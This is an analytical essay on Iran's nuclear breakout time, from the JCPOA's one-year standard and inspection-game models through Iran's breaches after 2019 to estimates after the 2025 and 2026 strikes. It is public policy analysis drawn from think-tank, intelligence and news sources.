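These comparisons assume that Iran would use plants that inspectors already knew about. Crisis Group reported that American intelligence considered a secret plant more likely, a route often called "sneak-out". It overstated the pattern when it claimed that virtually every country that had wanted nuclear weapons over the previous three decades had worked in secret, listing North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania. Eisenstadt notes that Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had all used known sites to produce material for weapons.

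The one-year figure does not measure how much warning others would have of a secret plant. Suppose that Iran hid 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges that each produced 4 SWU a year, for a total of 4,000. Making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU, so the plant would need about 16 months (5,360 ÷ 4,000 = 1.34 years). Others would have four months to respond if they found the plant after a year, and none if they found it after 16 months. The breakout time at Natanz could remain a year throughout.

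Such plants are hard to find. Eisenstadt explains that centrifuge plants are fairly small and need little electricity. They may leak radioactive material or give off electromagnetic radiation, but sensors can detect these only within a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. He expected a future secret plant to be small and work slowly to avoid attention. If someone did find it, Iran would probably keep inspectors out, and other governments would not know how much time they had left.

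American intelligence had a mixed record. The United States discovered Natanz and Fordow several years after work on them began, but several years before either could operate. It had suspected a North Korean enrichment programme for well over a decade, but did not learn of the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon until 2010, when North Korea showed the plant to a group of former American officials. It found a reactor in Syria in 2007, when construction was almost complete.

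The JCPOA dealt with this danger by monitoring what a secret plant would need. Inspectors could track Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20 years. Iran could not move material out of Natanz without a serious risk that inspectors would notice, so it would have to set up a secret supply of uranium and centrifuges. Each additional site or purchase would give intelligence services another chance to find the programme.

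This was a good reason to support the deal, but it had little to do with a one-year breakout time. If Iran had kept twice as many centrifuges at Natanz, the same monitoring could still have helped expose a secret plant. A larger legal programme might have made illegal purchases easier to hide, as FPRI argued, so the limits on declared plants probably gave some indirect protection, though no one could express it in months.

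### Cheating in small steps

Iran could also have broken the limits gradually, which analysts call "creep-out". Hayden and colleagues expected any cheating to be "always incremental and never egregious". Landau observed that Iran had already built up its programme this way. It had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to 19,000 without any single step provoking a decisive response.

FPRI described how this might work with the limit on enriched uranium. Iran could stop diluting or exporting the excess and blame a fault at a conversion plant or a delay in shipping. At the 100 kg a month that Albright expected, its stock would grow from 300 kg to 1,000 kg in seven months, which would cut its breakout time from 11.6 months to 5.8.

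Inspectors would see the stock growing, but other governments would have to decide when to stop accepting Iran's excuse. FPRI thought Iran could use the delay to demand concessions, since nobody was likely to start a war over Iran's failure to ship some uranium. That was one reason FPRI preferred to allow fewer centrifuges. Iran would then have to reinstall machines to shorten its breakout time, and it could not blame that on an accident.

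Under the interim agreement, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas should have stayed below 7.5 tonnes, but Heinonen found that none of the IAEA's later reports showed it below that amount. After the JCPOA took effect, Iran had trouble staying within its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The United States agreed to buy the excess instead of treating it as a possible violation.

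The Iran Watch panel worried that Iran would create a "background noise" of minor violations, then gradually commit more serious ones. Snapback was poorly suited to this approach because Iran had declared that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying. A government that used snapback over a small violation might therefore lose the whole agreement. The panel wanted the United States and its European partners to decide in advance how to respond to violations, because it thought they could not build a consensus during a crisis.

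A defender of the JCPOA could reply that small violations would be easy to recognise. The deal limited Iran's enriched uranium stockpile to 300 kg, so governments could tell that 500 kg was a violation without guessing Iran's intentions. They could also intervene well before the breakout time had fallen by half. But to do that, they needed a penalty serious enough to matter and mild enough that they would use it.

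### What formal models add

Mathematicians have studied how soon inspectors can expect to catch a violation. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, treated inspection as a game played in stages. In such games, a plant operator wants to cheat for as long as possible before being caught, and the inspector wants to minimize that time.

A simple case shows how the reasoning works. Inspectors visit a plant N times during a period of length T, check it again at the end and never miss a violation. The operator sees every visit and can start cheating immediately afterwards. The visits divide the period into N + 1 gaps, which together last for T. If the operator chooses one of the gaps at random and starts cheating at the beginning of it, the average time before detection is

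T / (N + 1)

The inspectors cannot reduce this average by changing the dates of their visits, because the gaps always add up to the same total. But they can space the visits evenly, which prevents the operator from doing any better. One visit in the middle of a year gives a detection time of six months. Weekly visits reduce it to seven days and daily visits to one day.

Surprise is more useful when the operator cannot tell whether an inspection has taken place, and so cannot wait for it to pass before cheating. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, a 1982 paper by the mathematician Harvey Diamond, shows that with one hidden inspection in a year, the best random schedule reduces the expected detection time to 1/e of a year, or about 134 days. This describes a satellite or a spy better than a team of inspectors at Natanz, whose visits the staff would almost certainly notice.

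Weekly visits were adequate for a one-year breakout time because, by the formula for visible inspections, inspectors would discover an open dash within about 2% of the year. This was no longer true when the breakout time later became very short. Crisis Group quotes an unnamed American diplomat who warned that the breakout time was approaching "the margin of error" because the IAEA visited only about once a week. NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* reports Brewer's proposal for daily visits.

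Early detection does not deter anyone by itself, as Iklé argued in 1961. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if cheating offers a smaller expected gain than compliance. An inspector may also do better by committing to a schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector with a limited number of visits trying to prevent, for example, a series of thefts of nuclear material. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

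*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models the decision to attack. One state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme while another watches it with imperfect information. If they have no deal, the watching state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent, even if it has already found the programme. Because its information may be wrong, it can wait too long and face a surprise bomb, or fight a war over a programme that was less advanced than it believed.

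The model also shows why the watching state cares about the deadline. Once the other state has a bomb, the two do not fight. The watching state settles for a share q of whatever they are disputing:

q = p_n + c_B

Here p_n is the watching state's chance of winning a war against its nuclear-armed rival, and c_B is what that war would cost the rival. The rival's bomb makes victory less likely, so the watching state has to accept a smaller share.

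If governments behave like this, they will spend some of any extra warning time waiting. A longer breakout time would give them more time to gather evidence but would not necessarily make them act earlier. The model assumes that the watching state is prepared to attack at the last moment, so it cannot show whether a real government would do so.

Bas and Coe's later theory predicts that states are most likely to agree to stop a weapons programme either very early or when success seems near. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but only the threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late one. Iran was two to three months from a bomb's worth of material in 2015, which makes the JCPOA look like a late deal. The theory therefore supports Chin and Lincy's view that the agreement depended on force.

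### What each side would have to show

Hayden and colleagues had good reasons to expect months of argument over ambiguous evidence, but less reason to expect such delay after inspectors had found Iran making weapons-grade uranium. To argue that a year was too short to respond to an open dash for a bomb, critics would have to show that governments would still wait for the Security Council, or would be too afraid of war to act at all.

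Defenders of a one-year breakout time would have to explain why the second six months mattered, since six months would probably be enough for air strikes and sanctions might fail even in 12. Their best argument is that governments might try diplomacy first and use force only if it failed, as Robert Einhorn expected. The extra months would also allow for error in the estimate, since a nominal year might be only six or seven months. But defenders would still have to show that the United States was willing to attack and that its bombs could stop the work at Fordow.

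Both sides could have looked at how long governments had taken to respond to earlier violations. The published arguments relied mostly on rough judgements, with "months" for diplomacy and "days" for air strikes. For secret plants, both sides would instead have needed to know how often intelligence services had found such plants before they produced enough material for a bomb.

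## How Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week

Iran's breakout time did not shorten immediately after Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put it at about a year in January 2019, according to the Arms Control Association. The Iran Primer, an online reference from the United States Institute of Peace, notes that Iran kept to its obligations for more than a year after the withdrawal.

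Iran then broke the limits one by one, at first in small steps. By June 2025 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week, although no government had reported an attempt to produce any.

### The first breaches

On 1 July 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had 205 kg of low-enriched uranium, not counting the fluorine in the gas. This was about 1% above the JCPOA's limit. A week later it reported that Iran was enriching to as much as 4.5%, above the limit of 3.67%.

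In January 2020 Iran announced that its programme no longer faced "any operational restrictions", though it let the inspectors stay. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former American nuclear official said they did not know, and thought that nobody else speculating in public did either. Iran then had just over 550 kg of enriched gas.

By 19 February Iran had 1,510 kg. Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months, the midpoint of a range from 3.1 to 4.6. The range was wide mainly because the IAEA had not published the average enrichment of the largest batch, which was somewhere between 2% and 4.5%.

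They left out the gas enriched to 2% or less, because Iran would have had to modify its cascades to use it. That left about 1,113 kg. If that gas was enriched to an average of 4.5%, Iran needed 900 kg of it for one bomb, so its existing stock was enough. If the average was 3.5%, Iran needed 1,250 kg and would also have had to enrich some natural uranium, which takes much longer.

Estimates of Iran's breakout time based on the IAEA's June 2020 report ranged from three to six months. According to a leaked assessment for Israel's defence minister that month, Iran would need six months to produce enough material for a bomb and about two years to build one.

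### Higher enrichment and fewer inspections

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist most closely associated with Iran's past weapons work. The next month Iran's parliament ordered the government to expand the nuclear programme unless Iran received sanctions relief. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Officials Express Support for Rejoining Iran Nuclear Deal*, the law's main demands were that Iran produce 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year, install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months and 1,000 IR-6s by the end of 2021, and end the extra inspections it had accepted under the JCPOA.

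Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021. That month Antony Blinken, Joe Biden's nominee for secretary of state, told senators the breakout time had fallen to "about three or four months". The Washington Institute's *What Did Confirmation Hearings Reveal About Biden’s Middle East Policy?* shows he was relying on public reports. Soon afterwards he warned that the breakout time could fall to weeks, according to The Independent's *Blinken warns Iran could be on course to have enough fuel*.

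In February 2021 Iran stopped the JCPOA's additional monitoring, leaving the IAEA with only its ordinary inspection rights. In April it began enriching to 60% with a cascade of IR-6 centrifuges. This was the first time it had made highly enriched uranium, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. The Iran Primer's *U.S. On Seventh Round of Nuclear Talks* reports that by December outside experts thought Iran might need as little as three weeks to produce enough uranium for one bomb. In March 2022 a State Department official put the minimum at one week.

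After that the official figures changed little. ABC News (2023) reported that Colin Kahl, by then the Pentagon's head of policy, told Congress in February 2023 that a breakout would take "about 12 days", compared with about 12 months in 2018. Blinken put it at one or two weeks in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Antony J. Blinken* (2024). US Strategic Command lowered its figure from 10–15 days to less than a week in 2025, according to Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb* (2025).

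### Why the 60% stock mattered most

Iran shortened its breakout time by installing better centrifuges and by accumulating uranium enriched to 60%. The standard calculation can separate the two effects.

In *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, Misztal and Ruhe (2022) of JINSA, an American think tank critical of the deal, listed the centrifuges that Iran had installed by February 2022. They rated an IR-6 at 5.8 times the output of an IR-1, and an IR-2m at 4.1 times. On that basis, all the machines together equalled about 14,240 IR-1s. At 0.9 SWU a year per IR-1, the machines could do roughly 12,800 SWU a year, nearly three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s that the JCPOA allowed.

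The table below shows how long each plant would need to make 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 49 kg of 60% enriched uranium needs only 62 more SWU.

| Centrifuges | Starting with the JCPOA's 300 kg of gas | Starting with 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | 11.6 months | 5 days |
| Iran's centrifuges in February 2022 | 4.1 months | 2 days |

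The better centrifuges alone would have cut the breakout time by about two thirds. The 60% uranium would have cut it to five days even if Iran had installed no new machines. Adjusting the cascades would take extra time, which helps explain why officials spoke of a week or two rather than two days.

Once Iran had about 50 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, adding more did little to shorten the time it needed to produce enough material for a first bomb. The larger stockpile mainly allowed it to produce material for more bombs soon afterwards. The usual measure of breakout time covers only the first bomb, so it hardly changed after early 2022 even though the programme kept growing.

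In a statement to Congress on 10 June 2025, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week, and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks (Kurilla, 2025, *Statement from General Michael “Erik” Kurilla*). Iran then had just over 400 kg of 60% uranium, almost twice as much as six months earlier. By the formula, turning 408 kg of this into 250 kg of 90% uranium, enough for ten weapons, takes about 640 SWU, or 18 days with Iran's centrifuges of February 2022. His three-week estimate therefore looks reasonable.

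### The margin of error

Inspectors were also losing access as the breakout time shrank. In January 2020 they were in the enrichment plants every day. After Iran reduced monitoring, they came only about once a week, which is why the American diplomat quoted earlier spoke of a "margin of error".

If inspectors had taken seven days to detect a breakout, more than 11 months of a 12-month breakout time would have remained, but only five days of Kahl's 12-day estimate, and nothing if Iran needed just a week. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* is probably right that inspectors would have detected enrichment to weapons grade, but perhaps too late for anyone to prevent it.

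International Crisis Group also quotes the diplomat as saying that Washington could gain time "th[r]ough military or other means", but had not settled on a threshold for acting. Credible evidence that Iran was moving towards weapons-grade material, or working on the weapon itself, would probably be enough. Because the breakout time was so short, the United States might learn of the enrichment only when it was finished, so it would have to respond to preparations.

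### The record from 2018 to 2025

The next table sets the main estimates beside Iran's steps and the responses of other countries.

| Date | Iran's step | Breakout estimate | Source of estimate | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Stays within the limits | About 12 months | Kahl, in 2023 | The United States leaves the deal and restores sanctions |
| July 2019 to February 2020 | Exceeds the stock limit, enriches to 4.5%, drops all operational limits | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard | Britain, France and Germany begin the dispute procedure |
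| June 2020 | Holds about 1,090 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5% | 3 to 6 months | Outside analysts | The IAEA's board criticises Iran over access to two sites |
| January 2021 | Resumes enrichment to 20% | 3 to 4 months | Blinken, citing public reports | The new US administration seeks talks |
| February to December 2021 | Cuts monitoring, enriches to 60%, installs more advanced centrifuges | As little as 3 weeks | Outside experts | Sabotage, then talks in Vienna |
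| March 2022 | Runs about 1,850 advanced centrifuges | As little as 1 week | State Department official | Talks continue |
| February 2023 | Enriches some uranium to 84% | About 12 days | Kahl | The IAEA asks for an explanation |
| July 2024 | Continues to expand its programme | 1 to 2 weeks | Blinken | The United States keeps adding sanctions |
| May to June 2025 | Holds more than 400 kg of 60% uranium | Less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025) | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach; Israel and the United States attack |

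### Six years of responses

Iran usually told the IAEA in advance when it was about to break a limit, and inspectors confirmed the breaches, so detection was seldom the problem. The delays came when other governments had to decide how to respond.

Britain, France and Germany waited six and a half months after the first breach before starting the JCPOA's dispute procedure in January 2020. Over those months, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to about four months. The dispute discussions soon became open-ended, so the case never reached the Security Council. The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020, but most Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

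The IAEA's board passed resolutions criticizing Iran in June 2020, twice in 2022 and twice in 2024. They dealt mainly with Iran's failure to cooperate over suspected undeclared material and sites, rather than its growing stock of enriched uranium. The board could censure Iran or refer it to the Security Council, but could not make it stop enriching uranium. Iran responded to the November 2022 resolution by starting 60% enrichment at Fordow.

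Sabotage may have contributed to the fall in breakout time. *US Intelligence Says Iran Is ‘Not Building a Nuclear Weapon’*, published by the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, describes Iran's move to 60% enrichment in April 2021 as a response to an Israeli attack on Natanz. Two months later, another suspected covert attack damaged Iran's main centrifuge factory, at Karaj. Iran then obstructed inspectors there for months, so outsiders knew less about how soon it could install more centrifuges. The attacks may still have delayed Iran's centrifuge programme, but its breakout time kept shrinking.

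The Biden administration hoped to restore the deal. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021, stalled in June after Iran elected a new president, and resumed late that year. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, according to the Arms Control Association. In December a senior American official complained that the talks were moving too slowly to finish before Iran's advances made the JCPOA "a corpse that cannot be revived".

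Even a successful negotiation would not have brought back the one-year breakout time. Iran could send its enriched uranium abroad and put its centrifuges in storage, but its engineers would still know how to run the advanced models. The Congressional Research Service reports that State Department officials accepted that the restored breakout time would be less than a year. According to The Jerusalem Post, the chief American negotiator, Robert Malley, argued that "several months" would still be much better than "a handful of weeks".

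Misztal and Ruhe calculated how a breakout would proceed under a restored deal. Their slower case has five steps:

- Iran takes three weeks to reinstall its advanced centrifuges.
- It makes about 590 kg of 3.67% uranium in 15 weeks.
- It spends two weeks rearranging the cascades.
- It makes about 140 kg of 20% uranium in just under five weeks.
- It makes about 28 kg of 90% uranium in a week and a half.

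The total is 26 weeks, or about six months. The original figure of 6.5 months came from counting four weeks to a month. If Iran first installed all the centrifuges it planned, the total would fall to 19 weeks, which is nearly four and a half months rather than the 4.8 originally given.

They considered this far too short, and wanted Iran to destroy its advanced machines or send them abroad. Yet they wrote that it would become difficult to detect a breakout and respond when the breakout time fell below two months. By that standard, even their faster case left more than twice the time needed. Their argument about how long the benefit would last was stronger, because the limits were due to loosen from 2026. The talks ended without an agreement.

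A more ambiguous warning came in February 2023, when news emerged that inspectors had found uranium enriched to 84%. In 2015, Crisis Group had expected such evidence to raise the alarm immediately. The discovery did cause alarm, but nobody treated it as the start of a breakout. Iran called it an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later said that Iran's information was consistent with this explanation. Henderson (2023), in *Is Iran Ready to Build a Nuclear Bomb or Not?*, noted that the CIA director still saw no decision to resume work on a weapon.

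The United States also relied on economic pressure. In July 2024 Blinken said it had imposed more than 600 sanctions and lifted none. When the interviewer said Iran was still advancing, he agreed that its capacity to make bomb material was growing. Kurilla estimated that Iran had earned more than $34 billion from crude oil exports in 2024, and that over 85% of its illicit oil went to China. The record supports those who had doubted that sanctions would change Iran's course within a year, although these sanctions lacked the international backing that the JCPOA's drafters had expected.

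### The strikes and snapback

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding largely concerned undeclared work Iran did up to the early 2000s (Iran International, *UN watchdog declares Iran in breach of nuclear non-proliferation duties*).

Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. It bombed Natanz and the nuclear complex at Esfahan, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the 12-day war. On 21 June the United States bombed Natanz, Esfahan and the underground plant at Fordow. More than three years had passed since an American official first put Iran's breakout time at as little as a week.

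The order of the attacks suggests that Israel was not trying to interrupt a breakout. Iran made most of its 60% uranium at Fordow, 166 kg in the last full reporting period compared with 19 kg at Natanz. Israel had no conventional weapon that could destroy Fordow, which is underground, and the plant remained standing for eight days after the war began. By the standard formula, the 13 cascades that had been enriching there could have made one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in three or four days, if Iran had the 60% stock at hand.

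Iran had an obvious motive to try to break out, but neither the Arms Control Association nor the Congressional Research Service reports that it did. This is only weak evidence about its leaders' intentions, because they may have moved the uranium elsewhere or expected an attack on Fordow at any moment. It does show that a breakout time of a few days does not predict what a government will do under pressure.

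Britain, France and Germany began the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions only after the strikes, more than six years after the first breach. They notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to use the procedure was due to expire. Russia and China opposed them, but the sanctions returned on schedule at the end of September.

### Capacity and intent

In March 2025, American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" (quoted in Tollast, 2025, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*). They judged that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though he was probably under growing pressure to do so. In May, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that Iran "almost certainly is not producing nuclear weapons", even though its breakout time was very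 short.

The evidence on whether Iran had decided to build a weapon did not change before the war. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, found that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence of such a decision. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the strikes, he described what Iran was able to do, saying it could have nuclear weapons within months or a year.

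All this supports the Arms Control Association's argument that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. In 2020 the association pointed out that Iran announced its breaches, let inspectors observe them and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. Iran seemed to be using its nuclear programme to bargain. Its breakout time had shortened by more than half, but there was no sign that its leaders had become more interested in building a bomb.

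Critics thought this separated the two questions too sharply. In Fox News' *Trump threatens Iran over nukes, DNI Gabbard claims Tehran not building bombs*, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies asked why Iran had invested so much in enrichment if it was not building a weapon. Iran's own explanation was weak. It said it wanted 4–5% uranium for power stations, but it had used much of it to make 20% uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023).

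A government can also want the ability to build a bomb quickly without having decided to build one. Kurilla described the threat of developing a nuclear weapon as one of the three pillars of Iran's regional strategy, and thought it had become more important as Iran's allies and missiles proved less effective. This would explain why Iran had a large stock of 60% enriched uranium but had not decided to build a weapon. The stock would still be dangerous, because Iran's leaders could change their minds much faster than they could rebuild a dismantled enrichment programme.

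There were some signs that Iran might decide to build a nuclear weapon. US intelligence reported in late 2024 that Iranian officials were talking more about the usefulness of nuclear weapons, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*. US assessments had also dropped an earlier statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a testable device. The breakout time indicated how little time others would have to respond after such a decision, but not whether Iran would make it.

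### A year that nobody tested

Critics of the JCPOA correctly predicted that Iran could shorten its breakout time in small steps without provoking a decisive response. It did so for almost six years. Iran announced most of what it was doing and did not need the excuses about technical faults or delayed shipments that FPRI had imagined. Other governments still could not agree on how to stop it.

Those years are less useful for judging the timetable that Hayden and colleagues proposed, because they expected months of argument over whether Iran had cheated, and few people disputed that Iran had exceeded the JCPOA's limits. The harder question was who was responsible for the deal's collapse, since Iran presented its breaches as a response to American sanctions.

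The strikes show that the United States and Israel were willing to use force, which many critics had doubted. But they attacked at a time they had chosen, without evidence that a breakout had begun, so they did not have to detect an attempt, agree on a response and stop Iran before it finished. In the Harvard Gazette's *For U.S., war with Iran may come down to markets and munitions* (2026), Blinken recalled that the Obama administration had considered military action too risky and feared that Iran would rebuild deeper underground. The strikes therefore cannot show whether that administration would have attacked during the year of breakout time it had negotiated.

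The main limit on both readings is that the United States left the deal first. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, wrote in 2022 that the year was meant to give governments time "to generate an international response". By the time Iran first broke one of the deal's limits, the United States was imposing sanctions that its European partners opposed, and China later bought most of Iran's illicit oil. Nobody can say how the six powers would have responded if Iran had broken the agreement first, while it still needed a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

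## What breakout time meant after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Before June 2025, estimates of Iran's breakout time relied mainly on data from inspectors, who measured how much uranium Iran had at each level of enrichment and counted the centrifuges in its enrichment plants. After the strikes, Iran stopped most cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors from the country on 4 July. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, but it could no longer check where that uranium was or how much had survived.

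Officials and experts continued to give estimates, ranging from a few weeks to "many years". They disagreed about the damage and were also estimating how long different things would take.

### Material, a bomb or a whole programme

Davenport reports that a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment said the strikes had set Iran's programme back by "maybe a few months". President Trump insisted that they had "obliterated" it. The Arms Control Association found it unclear what American officials were measuring. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* blamed much of the confusion on commentators who answered one question and applied the answer to another. A second CSIS article, *Disruption or Dismantlement*, estimated the breakout time itself. The table lists the main estimates from the weeks after the strikes.

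| Who made the estimate | Time given | What it timed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the programme |
| Pentagon | One to two years | Setback to the programme |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "Years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan |
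| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | A "matter of months" | Resuming some enrichment |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms control experts | A year | Building a weapon |
| CSIS | One to three months, or at least six to twelve | Making enough material for one bomb |
| Arms Control Association, worst case | "Only weeks" | Making enough material for one bomb |

Several of these could be true at once. Iran had 126 cascades of centrifuges installed before the war, and replacing them all might well take years. Grossi was talking about "a few cascades", which Iran could have running much sooner. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran did not have to rebuild all three sites to come close to a bomb again.

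Analysts also meant different things by "weapon." Before the strikes, according to CSIS, American analysts thought Iran would need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon once it had the material. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the location of the 60% uranium hardly mattered, because the strikes had destroyed the plant at Esfahan that could turn uranium into metal. Losing the plant could delay a bomb but not a breakout, because a breakout ends while the uranium is still a gas. The delay might be short, since Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory.

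### Why the stock decided the answer

Estimates of breakout time differed mainly because analysts assumed different things about Iran's 60% enriched uranium. In the first of its two cases, CSIS assumed that Iran could still reach all of it and had thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere. Iran would then need about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6s and another five to ten days to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The total of about seven weeks is within CSIS's range of one to three months.

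In the second case, the strikes had destroyed or buried the 60% and 20% uranium, so Iran had to start with uranium enriched to between 2% and 5%. It would need six months to a year to rebuild its capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up 15 to 20 cascades, and one or two months to enrich the uranium. These steps would take about nine to seventeen months if done one after another, so the lower end of CSIS's "at least 6-12 months" seems to require Iran to do some of them in parallel.

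Under the standard formula, breakout time depends heavily on the starting material. The next table uses the separative work calculated earlier for each kind of feed and an assumed IR-6 output of 5.2 SWU a year. It excludes the time needed to recover the uranium and install the machines.

| Best uranium Iran can reach | With 100 IR-6s | With 1,000 IR-6s |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 19.75% | 11 months | 5 weeks |
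| 3.67% | 3.4 years | 4 months |
| Natural | 10 years | 12 months |

A hundred centrifuges are fewer than Iran normally puts in a single cascade, but they could make enough material for a bomb in six weeks if they started with the 60% uranium. They would need more than three years if they started with uranium enriched for power stations.

Nobody outside Iran could rule out that it had a hundred hidden centrifuges. Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three bombed sites, but the IAEA had been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. After that, inspectors saw centrifuges only when Iran installed them, and Iran seems to have made them faster than it installed them.

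The uranium was probably in several places. The IAEA believed about half was in tunnels at Esfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that 265 to 287 kg was there, as much as 80 kg was at Fordow, and the rest was at Natanz, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of the uranium was gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly thought Iranians could still reach the Esfahan stock through a narrow opening.

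Iran would need only about 49 kg of this uranium for one bomb, or a ninth of the total. Even the smaller amount thought to be at Fordow might be enough. Air strikes would therefore have to destroy or bury nearly all the cylinders, including any that Iran had moved, to guarantee a much longer breakout time.

### A week and a year

On 22 February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, had warned that Iran was about a week away from having enough enriched uranium for at least one bomb. Six days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. American intelligence agencies, however, thought Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, and their estimate was the same after two months of war.

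In May, Reuters reported how long US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need to make the material and build a bomb (Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, 2026). Their estimate was three to six months before the strikes of June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. Those strikes had therefore added about six months, and the new war had not changed the estimate.

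"Set back by" is easy to misread because the length of a setback has to be added to the time Iran already needed. A setback of a few months, added to the three to six months Iran already needed, gives roughly the nine months to a weapon that CSIS attributed to the leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report. If the Pentagon's one to two years also referred to a bomb, Iran would have needed between 15 and 30 months, and different definitions would not explain the Pentagon's disagreement with the agencies.

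Reuters' sources said the new war had not changed the estimate partly because the United States had mostly attacked conventional military targets. Israel had hit some important nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, but analysts thought few major targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. Eric Brewer, the former intelligence official, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably deeper underground than American bombs could reach. American officials had considered sending troops into the Esfahan tunnels to seize the material.

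The agencies may have underestimated the damage. David Albright thought that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Rubio and others argued that Iran could no longer defend its nuclear sites against air attack. That would make an attempt to build a bomb easier to stop, but it would not make enrichment take longer.

Witkoff and the intelligence agencies could have been describing the same programme. Suppose Iran needed three months to dig out the uranium and install centrifuges, one week to enrich it to 90%, and six months to build the bomb. An official who counted only the enrichment would say "a week", while an analyst who counted from the decision to the finished weapon would say "just over nine months".

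But Witkoff's figure depended on Iran having enough working centrifuges. Enriching enough 60% uranium to weapons grade for one bomb takes 62 SWU. To do that in a week, Iran would need about 620 working IR-6s, with the uranium already connected to them. It had far more capacity than that before June 2025, but nobody had shown that it still did. In June 2026 both Iran and the IAEA said that Iran was not enriching uranium. A week was a reasonable estimate of how little enrichment the uranium still needed, but it was misleading as a warning of how soon Iran could finish enriching it.

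### A deal that counted uranium instead of months

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum meant to end the war. According to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), which relied on American officials who had read the draft to journalists, the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. In return, the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. NDTV's *"Going To Happen"* reports that the IAEA was to supervise the nuclear work and that the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a broader agreement.

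The reported terms did not include a minimum breakout time. One likely reason is that negotiators could no longer calculate one. In July 2025 the Arms Control Association had warned that inspectors probably could not establish a credible baseline for future limits, because too much uranium and too many centrifuges might be missing. The JCPOA's negotiators could trade limits on centrifuges against limits on uranium because they knew how much of each Iran had.

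A breakout calculation would still have been useful for judging the deal. If Iran diluted 440 kg of 60% uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium, it would have about 8.8 tonnes. That would be enough for eleven bombs if Iran enriched it again, but each would take 1,760 SWU instead of 62. With 1,000 IR-6s, the breakout time would rise from four days to about four months. Restoring a breakout time close to a year would also require removing the diluted uranium from Iran or keeping the number of centrifuges very low.

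The deal ended before that problem could arise. Iran attacked American bases across the Middle East in July, and by September Trump was not seeking talks, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, later accused Trump of tearing up the agreement, as TASS's *Iranian official reveals why Tehran did not respond to Vance’s proposal* reports. Trump said Iran had not done what it was supposed to do.

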